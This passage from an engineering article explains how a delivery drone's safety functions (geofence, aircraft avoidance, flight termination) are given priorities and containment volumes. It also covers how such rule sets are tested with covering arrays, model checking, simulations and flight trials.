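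The ground risk buffer is added to this. The usual rule sets its width equal to the greatest height the drone could reach. With the draft's formulas, the contingency volume extends to about 141 metres above the ground, and the buffer is about 143 metres wide. This width is sufficient only if the control surfaces are locked. In one of the CAA's examples, a winged drone that loses power at about 150 metres but can still glide needs a buffer of almost 3 km.

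If the operator controls a square of land with 1 km sides, the two strips take up 271 metres on each side. That leaves a flight volume with 458-metre sides, or 21% of the land. The operator could ask for more land, but the CAA bases the ground risk on the most densely populated part of the whole footprint. If a wider strip takes in the edge of a village and raises the maximum density from 50 to 500 people per km², this drone moves up a ground risk class. In airspace with a low collision risk, that would raise the assurance level from 3 to 4, and the operator would have to show that the drone's essential components meet an airworthiness design standard.

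A narrow volume, by contrast, leaves the drone little room to drift. The CAA suggests that airspace within 50 feet of a power line may count as an area where crewed aircraft are very unlikely to fly, which makes an inspection flight easier to approve. But heliguy's *BVLOS drone ops in AAE's*, a drone retailer's summary of the policy, says the contingency volume must fit inside that airspace, and that a small contingency volume may force termination if the drone enters it. Fifty feet is about 15 metres, and the allowance for position and map errors takes up almost half of that. The power-line drone would rarely meet an aircraft, but an ordinary gust could end its flight. It should therefore fly slowly, and only where falling would not endanger anyone.

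### Descending instead of turning

The 128-metre strip guarantees that the drone has room to turn back, but an outward turn may not take it far enough from the aircraft. Suppose the drone is flying along the edge of its flight volume when an aircraft approaches from behind on the same line. The drone can turn 45 degrees outwards, hold that course for almost 5 seconds and turn parallel to the boundary again. This moves it 111 metres sideways, but it needs 152 metres to leave the near-collision zone. It would need 610 metres to stay "well clear", which ASTM defines as 2,000 feet horizontally or 250 feet vertically.

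Descending takes much less space, because the drone leaves the near-collision zone after 30 metres. At 5 m/s, with a 2-second delay, this takes 8 seconds. To get well clear vertically, the drone must descend 76 metres, which takes about 17 seconds. It can make either descent without approaching its boundary, or while turning back from it.

Descending solves the problem if all of these conditions hold:

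- the other aircraft is level with the drone or above it, and isn't descending;
- the drone has at least 8 seconds before the closest approach;
- there is enough height between the drone and any obstacles.

If trees and power lines require the drone to stay above 40 metres, it can descend at most 60 metres from its cruising height. That takes it out of the near-collision zone but does not put it well clear of the aircraft. The second condition is that the drone's sensors detect the aircraft early enough. If a light aircraft approaches head-on at 50 m/s, the two close at 70 m/s, so the drone has to detect it at least 560 metres away.

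The first condition will sometimes fail, because ASTM expects low-flying helicopters and crop dusters in this airspace. If a helicopter is coming in to land, for example, the drone might do better to climb, as long as the contingency volume extends high enough. This is another reason to plan the volume in three dimensions.

### When no manoeuvre works

Suppose a gust has carried the drone into the contingency volume, and it is heading outwards. A light aircraft with two people aboard approaches from inside the volume at the same height, and the drone has no time to descend clear of it. The software has three options: keep going and end the flight before the outer edge, turn back towards the aircraft, or leave the volume and return when the aircraft has passed. The following numbers are illustrative.

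If the drone ends its flight, the expected number of deaths on the ground is the population density times the area in which the falling drone would kill someone. With a lethal area of 10 m², this is

50 per km² × 10 m² = 0.0005 deaths over farmland, and

5,000 per km² × 10 m² = 0.05 deaths over a town.

If the drone turns back, it stays inside but leaves the encounter unresolved. Suppose this has a 1% chance of causing a collision that kills both people in the aircraft. The expected number of deaths is 0.02. The CAA likewise treats every collision between a drone and a crewed aircraft as catastrophic. The two options are equal at

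0.02 / 10 m² = 2,000 people per km².

Below that density, ending the flight does less expected harm, and above it, turning back does.

Leaving the volume also has risks. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the drone still hits the light aircraft (0.002 expected deaths), a 1% chance that it fails to return and falls on a town of 5,000 people per km² (0.0005), and a 1 in 100,000 chance that it hits an airliner outside the volume and kills 150 people (0.0015). The total is 0.004 expected deaths.

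| People per km² below | End the flight | Turn back inside | Leave and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 500 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

On these numbers, leaving is the best option above 400 people per km². The rules forbid it for good reason. The CAA generally accepts the lowest level of containment next to any kind of airspace because it expects a drone that leaves its permitted volume to end its flight immediately. If the drone could keep flying, the operator would also have to assess the traffic outside. A fault that made the drone leave might also prevent it from returning, so its chance of failing to return could be far higher than 1%.

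An operator can get most of the benefit legally by asking for an escape strip in advance. The contingency volume can be wider on some sides than others. If there is empty farmland and little air traffic to the west, the operator can apply for an extra 300 metres there and set the software to favour escapes in that direction. For flights beyond the pilot's sight, the CAA must approve the volume before the operator uses it.

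The comparison between ending the flight and turning back is sensitive to its assumptions. The two options are equal at 400 people per km² if the chance of a collision is 0.2% instead of 1%, and at 10,000 if it is 5%. A drone in free fall drops 30 metres in about 2.5 seconds, which can help it avoid an aircraft at the same height or above. If the aircraft is lower, the drone may fall into its path, and an extra 0.5% chance of a collision from falling would halve the threshold to 1,000.

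A parachute reduces the harm on the ground but changes the risk in the air. At 5 m/s, the drone takes 6 seconds to descend 30 metres, and it cannot steer. It also drifts, so it needs a wider ground risk buffer. The CAA's formula gives about 266 metres for a fall from 141 metres in an 8 m/s wind, if the parachute takes 2 seconds to open. A parachute is therefore most useful over towns with light air traffic, if the operator has room for the buffer.

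### The complete rule set

The rules use two lines inside the contingency volume. The *turn-back line*, 88 metres from the outer edge, is the last point from which a drone heading straight out can complete its turn. The *termination line* is 17 metres from the edge, which allows for position errors and the half-second the termination unit needs. At 20 m/s, the drone flies from one line to the other in less than 4 seconds.

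Before the flight, the operator loads a map that marks the ground as sparse or populated. The limit for sparse ground is 500 people per km², a quarter of the calculated threshold, to allow for errors in the estimates. Ground without reliable data counts as populated.

The software first looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the aircraft, the terrain and the boundary together, such as descending while turning inwards. It uses the following order only if it finds none.

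| Position of the drone | Priority order |
|---|---|
| Before the turn-back line | Aircraft avoidance, terrain avoidance, geofence, landing or return |
| Past the turn-back line, over sparse ground | The same order, so the drone keeps moving away from the aircraft |
| At the turn-back line, over populated ground | Geofence, aircraft avoidance, terrain avoidance, landing or return |
| At the termination line | Flight termination, whatever else is active |

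Each row is a single ranked list, so the rules can't form a cycle. Aircraft avoidance ranks above terrain avoidance because nobody is aboard the drone. In the third row, the geofence controls the turn and aircraft avoidance can still control the height. "Sparse" and "populated" describe the ground where the drone would fall if its motors stopped at the termination line. The remaining rules are in the next table.

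| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Inhibits | Aircraft avoidance can't order a descent below 40 metres. The software can't choose to end the flight over sparse ground if the other aircraft is lower than the drone or only one sensor has detected it; the drone turns back instead. |
| Latching | Aircraft avoidance keeps control for at least 2 seconds and until the aircraft is moving away, unless the drone reaches one of the two lines. The choice at the turn-back line stands until the drone is 20 metres inside the flight volume or its flight has ended. |
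| Operator before the flight | Check the map, look for events that would draw a crowd, and mark their locations as populated. |
| Operator during the flight | Order a landing or mark more ground as populated. The operator can't block flight termination at the termination line. |
| Default | The software never waits for the operator during an encounter. |
| Lost link | If the drone carries its own aircraft sensors, it flies home under the same rules. If it depends on sensors on the ground, it lands at the nearest surveyed site inside the flight volume. |

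The operator has no part in the final choice because the drone has less than 4 seconds between the two lines, and the earlier time budget for an aircraft conflict was 6 seconds. The lost-link rule needs two versions because ASTM allows parts of a detect-and-avoid system to be on the ground. A drone that relies on ground parts loses its protection against aircraft when it loses its link, so it should land soon. The CAA also counts the start of an automatic failsafe as a loss of control, which requires emergency procedures, so the operator has to include the lost-link return and landing in them.

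The termination unit stays outside the arbiter. The CAA's draft calls for such a unit to be separate from the flight controls and independent of the drone's other systems, for example by using its own position sensor. The arbiter can choose a course that leads to the termination line, but it can't stop the unit from acting there. If it could, one fault in the arbiter might disable both aircraft avoidance and containment. Unlike this design, NASA's Moral Compass compares all the dangers in one selector.

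Suppose the drone reaches the turn-back line 6 seconds before its closest approach to an aircraft at the same height. After a 2-second delay, it can descend 20 metres in the time left, which is not enough to leave the near-collision zone. Over a village, it turns back and makes that descent anyway. Over farmland, it descends while continuing outwards, and its motors stop about 4 seconds after it crosses the turn-back line. If it then falls freely, it would be about 39 metres below the aircraft's height at the closest approach. A drone with wings would fall somewhat more slowly, so the designer should measure its fall in a drop test.

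### Objections to the rule set

Population maps are a poor guide to where people are at a given moment. For drones that fly up to 500 feet, the CAA suggests maps with squares of more than 200 metres a side. At 50 people per km², a 200-metre square contains two people on average. If 100 people watch a football match there, the density is 2,500 per km², and ending the flight becomes the worse choice. The operator's check for events helps with matches and markets, but not with an unannounced school walk. A camera that looks for people below could correct the map, but it would add another trigger that can fail.

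Flight termination also cannot be undone. The aircraft might turn away a second after the motors stop, or the alert might have been false. ASTM allows equipment for low-risk airspace to give hazardously misleading information up to once in 1,000 flight hours. At that limit, the fleet that flies 500,000 hours a year would have 500 cases annually. If just one of them occurred each year while a drone was at the turn-back line over sparse ground, the fleet would lose a drone a year to a false alarm. Requiring a second sensor only partly solves this problem, because when that sensor misses a real aircraft, the drone turns back towards it.

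The best argument against the rule set is that a simpler rule may be almost as good and much easier to check. Suppose the fleet has one unsolvable conflict a year, with an 80% chance of happening over ground with 50 people per km² and a 20% chance over a town with 5,000 people per km².

| Rule | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Always turn back | 0.02 |
| Always end the flight | 0.0104 |
| Choose by population density | 0.0044 |

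Choosing by density prevents 0.006 deaths a year compared with always ending the flight, or about one death in 170 years. A software error that dropped one extra drone on a town every eight years would cancel that gain. A regulator could reasonably decide that the extra map, sensor and tests aren't worth it, especially since inspectors can understand "end the flight before the edge" without studying the software.

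Most operators would do better to plan routes so that the ground risk buffer contains only sparsely populated ground. Always ending the flight then causes 0.0005 expected deaths per conflict, and the designer can leave out the density rule because it would also end the flight every time. The drone still needs the wide contingency volume and the option to descend, because they prevent most conflicts from reaching this point. The density rule is worth its complexity only for operators who must fly beside towns, and they should first show that their maps and sensors are accurate enough to improve on the simple rule.

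## Testing the priorities and judging the evidence

Once the delivery drone has a rule set, its designer needs evidence that the rules work when several functions trigger close together. Tests of single functions can't provide this, because a function that runs alone gets control as soon as it triggers.

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, measured how much tests of single functions miss. They simulated a car with four functions: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. Engineers had written two alternative sets of rules to resolve the conflicts they knew about. The researchers counted a failure only if the car broke a safety requirement with all four functions running but met it in the same scenario with only the function responsible for that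 requirement running. Testing each function alone would therefore have missed every failure they counted.

The best search method found an average of 5.9 failures under one set of rules and 7.2 under the other. The company's engineers reviewed four of the failures and hadn't known about any of them.

Tests that aimed only to exercise every branch of the arbiter's code reached all of them, but found an average of only 0.4 and 1.8 failures in the same 12 hours. Tests that also tried to break the safety requirements found 2.1 and 2.8. The best method did both, and also looked for moments when the arbiter replaced a function's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking. Code coverage is therefore weak evidence that an arbiter is safe, although these results don't show how often the failures would happen in traffic.

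### When order and spacing change the result

Suppose the drone has a simpler arbiter than the one in the worked design, one that lets whichever function triggers first finish its manoeuvre before another takes control. Aircraft avoidance descends straight ahead for 2 seconds. The geofence turns the drone until it is no longer heading outwards, which takes 5.6 seconds and 71 metres. The drone is flying straight at its boundary at 20 m/s, and the geofence triggers 80 metres from the boundary.

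| Order and gap | Result |
|---|---|
| Geofence, then aircraft avoidance 1 second later | The drone stays inside, but starts its descent 4.6 seconds late |
| Aircraft avoidance, then geofence 1 second later | The geofence waits 1 second, only 60 metres remain, and the drone leaves its area |
| Aircraft avoidance, then geofence 1.7 seconds later | The geofence waits 0.3 seconds, 74 metres remain, and the drone stays inside |

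The geofence can wait at most 0.45 seconds because it has only 9 metres to spare. A tester who tried only the 1.7-second gap would conclude that the arbiter was safe. The most useful gaps to test are therefore those just above and just below the point where a waiting function runs out of time.

### Covering more orders with fewer tests

If all six of the drone's functions trigger once, they can do so in 6! = 720 orders. With three possible gaps between each trigger and the next, there are

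720 × 3⁵ = 174,960 cases.

At one minute per simulation, a single computer would need about four months to run them all, before changing the wind or the height.

A *sequence covering array* is a smaller set of tests that includes every order of any two, three or more events, with other events allowed in between. *Efficient Methods for Interoperability Testing Using Event Sequences* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) gives an array of 10 tests that covers every three-event order of six events. So few tests can cover all 120 three-event orders because each test includes all six events and so contains 20 of them. Covering every four-event order takes 36 tests, and covering every two-event order takes two, one sequence and its reverse.

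The method came from a US Air Force system that connected five devices to a laptop. Its eight set-up steps had about 7,000 valid and distinct orders, and someone had to plug in the devices by hand for each test. The testers ran 18 tests and found several errors that no pair of steps could explain, so the two-test array would have missed them.

The drone's tests need an adjustment because no function can follow flight termination. Eight tests cover every possible order of any three of the other five functions. Ending each test with flight termination also covers every ordered pair of those functions followed by termination.

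Gaps, wind and sensor faults have no order of their own, so the designer can choose their settings with an ordinary covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of settings for any three conditions. In an example from NIST (2019), the US standards institute, 10 conditions can each be on or off. Testing every combination would take 1,024 tests. An array needs fewer because each test covers one combination from each of the 120 groups of three conditions. Ordinary arrays assume that order has no effect, as *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) points out, so the drone needs both ordinary arrays and arrays that account for order.

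Covering arrays can still miss failures in three ways.

- A sequence array treats a one-second gap and a one-minute gap as the same order, so it would miss the boundary failure in the example unless the designer also varied the gaps.
- A failure may need more events or conditions than the array covers. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a trade article, three or fewer settings caused almost 90% of the failures in one web server. A three-way array could have missed the rest, and the share for a drone could be quite different.
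- One function can hide another. If the first function keeps control for the whole test, the test shows little about the other five.

### From model checking to field trials

*Model checking* is an automatic search through every state that a simplified model of the software can reach. A model of the drone's arbiter might include six triggers that are each on or off, seven possible sources of control (the six functions and the normal controller) and a timer with 21 values. That makes at most 64 × 7 × 21 = 9,408 states, few enough for a computer to search completely.

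The designer has to write each requirement as a statement that is either true or false. For the simpler arbiter, one such statement is: whenever the geofence triggers, it has control within 0.4 seconds. In the notation that model checkers use, this becomes

G (geofence triggers → F≤0.4 s geofence has control),

where G means "at all times" and F≤0.4 s means "at some point in the next 0.4 seconds". The model checker would reject the arbiter and return a counterexample, such as aircraft avoidance triggering one second before the geofence. The designer can then shorten the hold or make the geofence trigger earlier.

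The model leaves out most of the physics, so later stages have to test what it assumes.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Whether any sequence of triggers in the model breaks a stated requirement | Whether the model matches the drone, or whether 0.4 seconds is soon enough |
| Simulation with injected triggers | How manoeuvres combine in thousands of encounters | Effects that the simulated physics and sensors leave out |
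| Hardware in the loop: the real onboard computer connected to a simulator | Whether the computer meets its deadlines when several functions run at once | The effects of real wind, vibration and radio interference |
| Field trials | How the whole machine behaves in real conditions | How it handles rare coincidences, or encounters too dangerous to stage |

*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar series of test stages for safety monitors at the aircraft maker Volocopter, starting with recorded flight logs instead of model checking. One requirement was that the remote-control system switch to its backup controller within 200 milliseconds of losing the main one. The engineers kept the requirements unchanged from stage to stage and rewrote only the software that fed data to the monitors. This makes the results easier to compare, because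 a new violation can't come from a reworded requirement. Unlike a model checker, though, these monitors can detect a violation only if it happens during a test.

Field trials alone can't prove that a complex machine is safe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* cites an estimate that traditional testing of an autonomous control system could take hundreds of billions of hours. Trials can begin at lower risk. In the study's proposed formation flight, the wingman could first follow a computer simulation of the lead aircraft, or a simulator with a pilot on the ground, before two real aircraft fly together.

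### NASA's flights with several hazards

*Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, describes NASA's careful bench tests of risk-assessment software for a small drone with eight rotors. The engineers inserted faults into recorded flight logs, then replayed the logs through the software in 92 configurations. The first pass exposed a design error, and after correcting it they repeated every case successfully.

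The tests didn't cover combinations of faults across the five parts of the risk model, because the model treated those parts as independent. This saved a lot of work, but the parts of a real drone may share a power supply, so their faults may not be independent.

The flights took place over an empty range with virtual buildings and crowds. The aircraft was supposed to hover if a building was within 50 feet, and to land if a crowd was below it or its battery was low. The table gives examples of hazards that were active at the same time.

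| Flight | Active hazards | Selected action |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2022, commands logged only | Nearby building, low battery over a crowd, boundary crossed | Land immediately |
| Flight 97 | Nearby building, crowd below | Fly to assigned landing point |
| Flight 97, later | Nearby building, denser crowd below | Land immediately |
| Flight 115 | Nearby building, crowd below | Fly to assigned landing point |

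The software followed its priority table every time. But in each of these examples, landing took priority over hovering, so they all tested the same part of the ranking. During the March flight, the low-battery estimate, which still needed calibration, triggered a landing request at each of the last four test points, so the software would have selected a landing whatever the other hazards were.

The flights also provided little evidence about hazards that arrive a second apart. In the logged flights, the drone didn't carry out the selected actions, so its response to one hazard couldn't affect the next. In the later flights, it carried them out, but the pilot took over after each response. Latching and release matter most when a second trigger occurs during a manoeuvre, so that case needs its own tests.

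One of the most useful results came from an unplanned event on Flight 115. As the drone approached a virtual building, its telemetry signal weakened briefly, and the commercial autopilot's own failsafe began flying the drone to a landing site before NASA's software could respond to the building. The pilot stopped the drone in a hover and waited about a minute for the signal to recover. The arbiter didn't control this failsafe, so the priority table couldn't settle a conflict with it. A designer should therefore include the failsafes of every purchased component in the inventory of safety functions.

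Ancel and colleagues conclude that the flights with virtual hazards gave good evidence that the software worked as its designers intended (verification), but didn't fully show that the design was right for a real city (validation).

### Five spacecraft and 2,000 simulations

Simulation can cover far more situations than flight tests can. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, simulated five small spacecraft inspecting a stationary spacecraft. The five had to avoid collisions, limit their speed, stay within a kilometre and keep their sensors from pointing at the Sun.

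The researchers used Monte Carlo testing, running 2,000 simulations of 500 seconds each from varied starting points with one central safety controller. They then repeated the simulations from the same starting points with a separate safety controller on each spacecraft. Each separate controller had access to the other spacecraft's positions, but not to the commands they were receiving.

| Safety controller | Runs without a failure |
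|---|---|
| Central | 2,000 (100%) |
| Separate | 1,819 (90.95%) |
| Separate, after removing one Sun limit | 2,000 (100%) |

All 181 failures involved the limit requiring each spacecraft to avoid positions where turning to look at another would point its sensor at the Sun. The calculation assumed that each spacecraft could accelerate at its maximum rate to stay clear of these positions. When several spacecraft faced conflicting limits, some couldn't do so, and the others lacked that information. The central controller could adjust all five commands together.

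Dunlap and colleagues suggest changing how early the limit starts to restrict movement, or relaxing or removing it when necessary. They tested only complete removal, which confirmed the cause but didn't show that a controller could safely drop the limit partway through a conflict.

The central controller had no failures in 2,000 runs, but if the starting points were a random sample, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence. The researchers discarded starting points that already broke a limit, and tested the fuel limit separately with one spacecraft. A central controller also has to communicate with every machine, which may be impossible for drones from different operators. For those drones, the 181 failures are more relevant, and are a reason to exchange planned manoeuvres as well as positions.

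### A checklist for the assessor

An assessor who has to approve a machine can ask the designer for seven things. The examples use the delivery drone.

| Ask for | A strong answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each conflicting pair | Results for both orders and several gaps | "Each function passed its own tests" |
| A reason for each ranking | The expected harm either way, with the source of each number | "Safety-critical functions come first", when all six are safety-critical |
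| Behaviour when a trigger is false | Tests with a false aircraft alert while the geofence is active | An overall false-alarm rate |
| The release condition | A measurable condition, with tests of what takes control next | "Control returns when the danger has passed" |
| The operator's default | The action the drone takes if nobody answers by the deadline | "The system alerts the operator" |
| Logs that show which function won | Every active trigger, when it started, which function had control and which had to wait | A record of the drone's movements |
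| A repeat of the analysis after each software update | Dated results for the version in service | "The priority rules haven't changed" |

An assessor needs the logs because the winning command alone isn't enough to reconstruct a conflict. If the drone turns inwards, a record of its movements won't show that aircraft avoidance was also active and was delayed by three seconds. In NASA's design, the selector also calculated its own response from the raw data, and used it if it differed from the risk-assessment software's recommendation. An assessor should check how often the two differed, since a selector that regularly overrides a faulty recommendation could hide the fault.

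Correcting one conflict can create another, so after any change to the arbiter, manual or automatic, the designer should repeat all the conflict tests, not just the one that failed. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* describes software that resolved the conflicts in two industrial driving systems in less than 16 hours. At that speed, a company could change its arbiter every day, but only if it could rerun the tests as quickly.

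### Retraining a perception model

The checklist's last weak answer is especially misleading for a machine with learned components. A *perception model* is software that has learned from examples to recognise objects in sensor data. Retraining it can change when safety functions trigger, even if nobody edits the arbiter.

Suppose the drone uses a camera to detect aircraft, and the company retrains the model to reduce false alarms. The new model raises fewer false alarms overall, but it mistakes blurred clouds for aircraft more often when gusts shake the camera. Gusts also push the drone towards the geofence, so a larger share of the false alarms now happens near it.

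| Per 10,000 flight hours | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft alerts | 100 | 80 |
| Alerts while the geofence is active | 5 | 20 |
| Of these, real aircraft | 4 | 4 |

A test of the retrained model alone would show an improvement, because there are fewer alerts and the drone detects just as many real aircraft. But conflicts with the geofence are four times as frequent, and the share involving a real aircraft has fallen from 80% to 20%. In the earlier example, where one function prevents two deaths and another prevents one, the first deserved priority only if more than 45% of its triggers were real. With those values, the existing priority order would be wrong after retraining, because 20% is below that threshold.

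Retraining the main controller can have a similar effect. If it learns to save time by flying closer to obstacles and the boundary, terrain avoidance and the geofence will trigger together more often.

Before releasing a new model, the company can replay recorded flights through the old and new versions and count how often each pair of functions triggers at the same time. It can then run the new model on a few drones that log its alerts without acting on them, as NASA did with its first flights. Neither test shows how the drone's response to a new alert would affect what happens next, so the company still needs simulations in which the drone acts on its alerts.

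In service, the company should track the following for each model version:

- how often each pair of functions is active together, and how far apart they trigger;
- what share of those triggers are real;
- which function gets control and how long the other waits;
- how often the drone finds no manoeuvre that satisfies both.

The company also needs a threshold for investigating. In 5,000 hours, the old model would produce an average of 2.5 coincidences with the geofence, and the new one 10. If the company investigates whenever it counts seven or more in that time, and coincidences occur independently, it has an 87% chance of catching the change and a 1.4% chance of a false alarm. A fleet that flies 500,000 hours a year reaches 5,000 hours in less than four days. An operator with five drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year needs a full year, so small operators should pool their data or rely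 on the manufacturer to do the counting.
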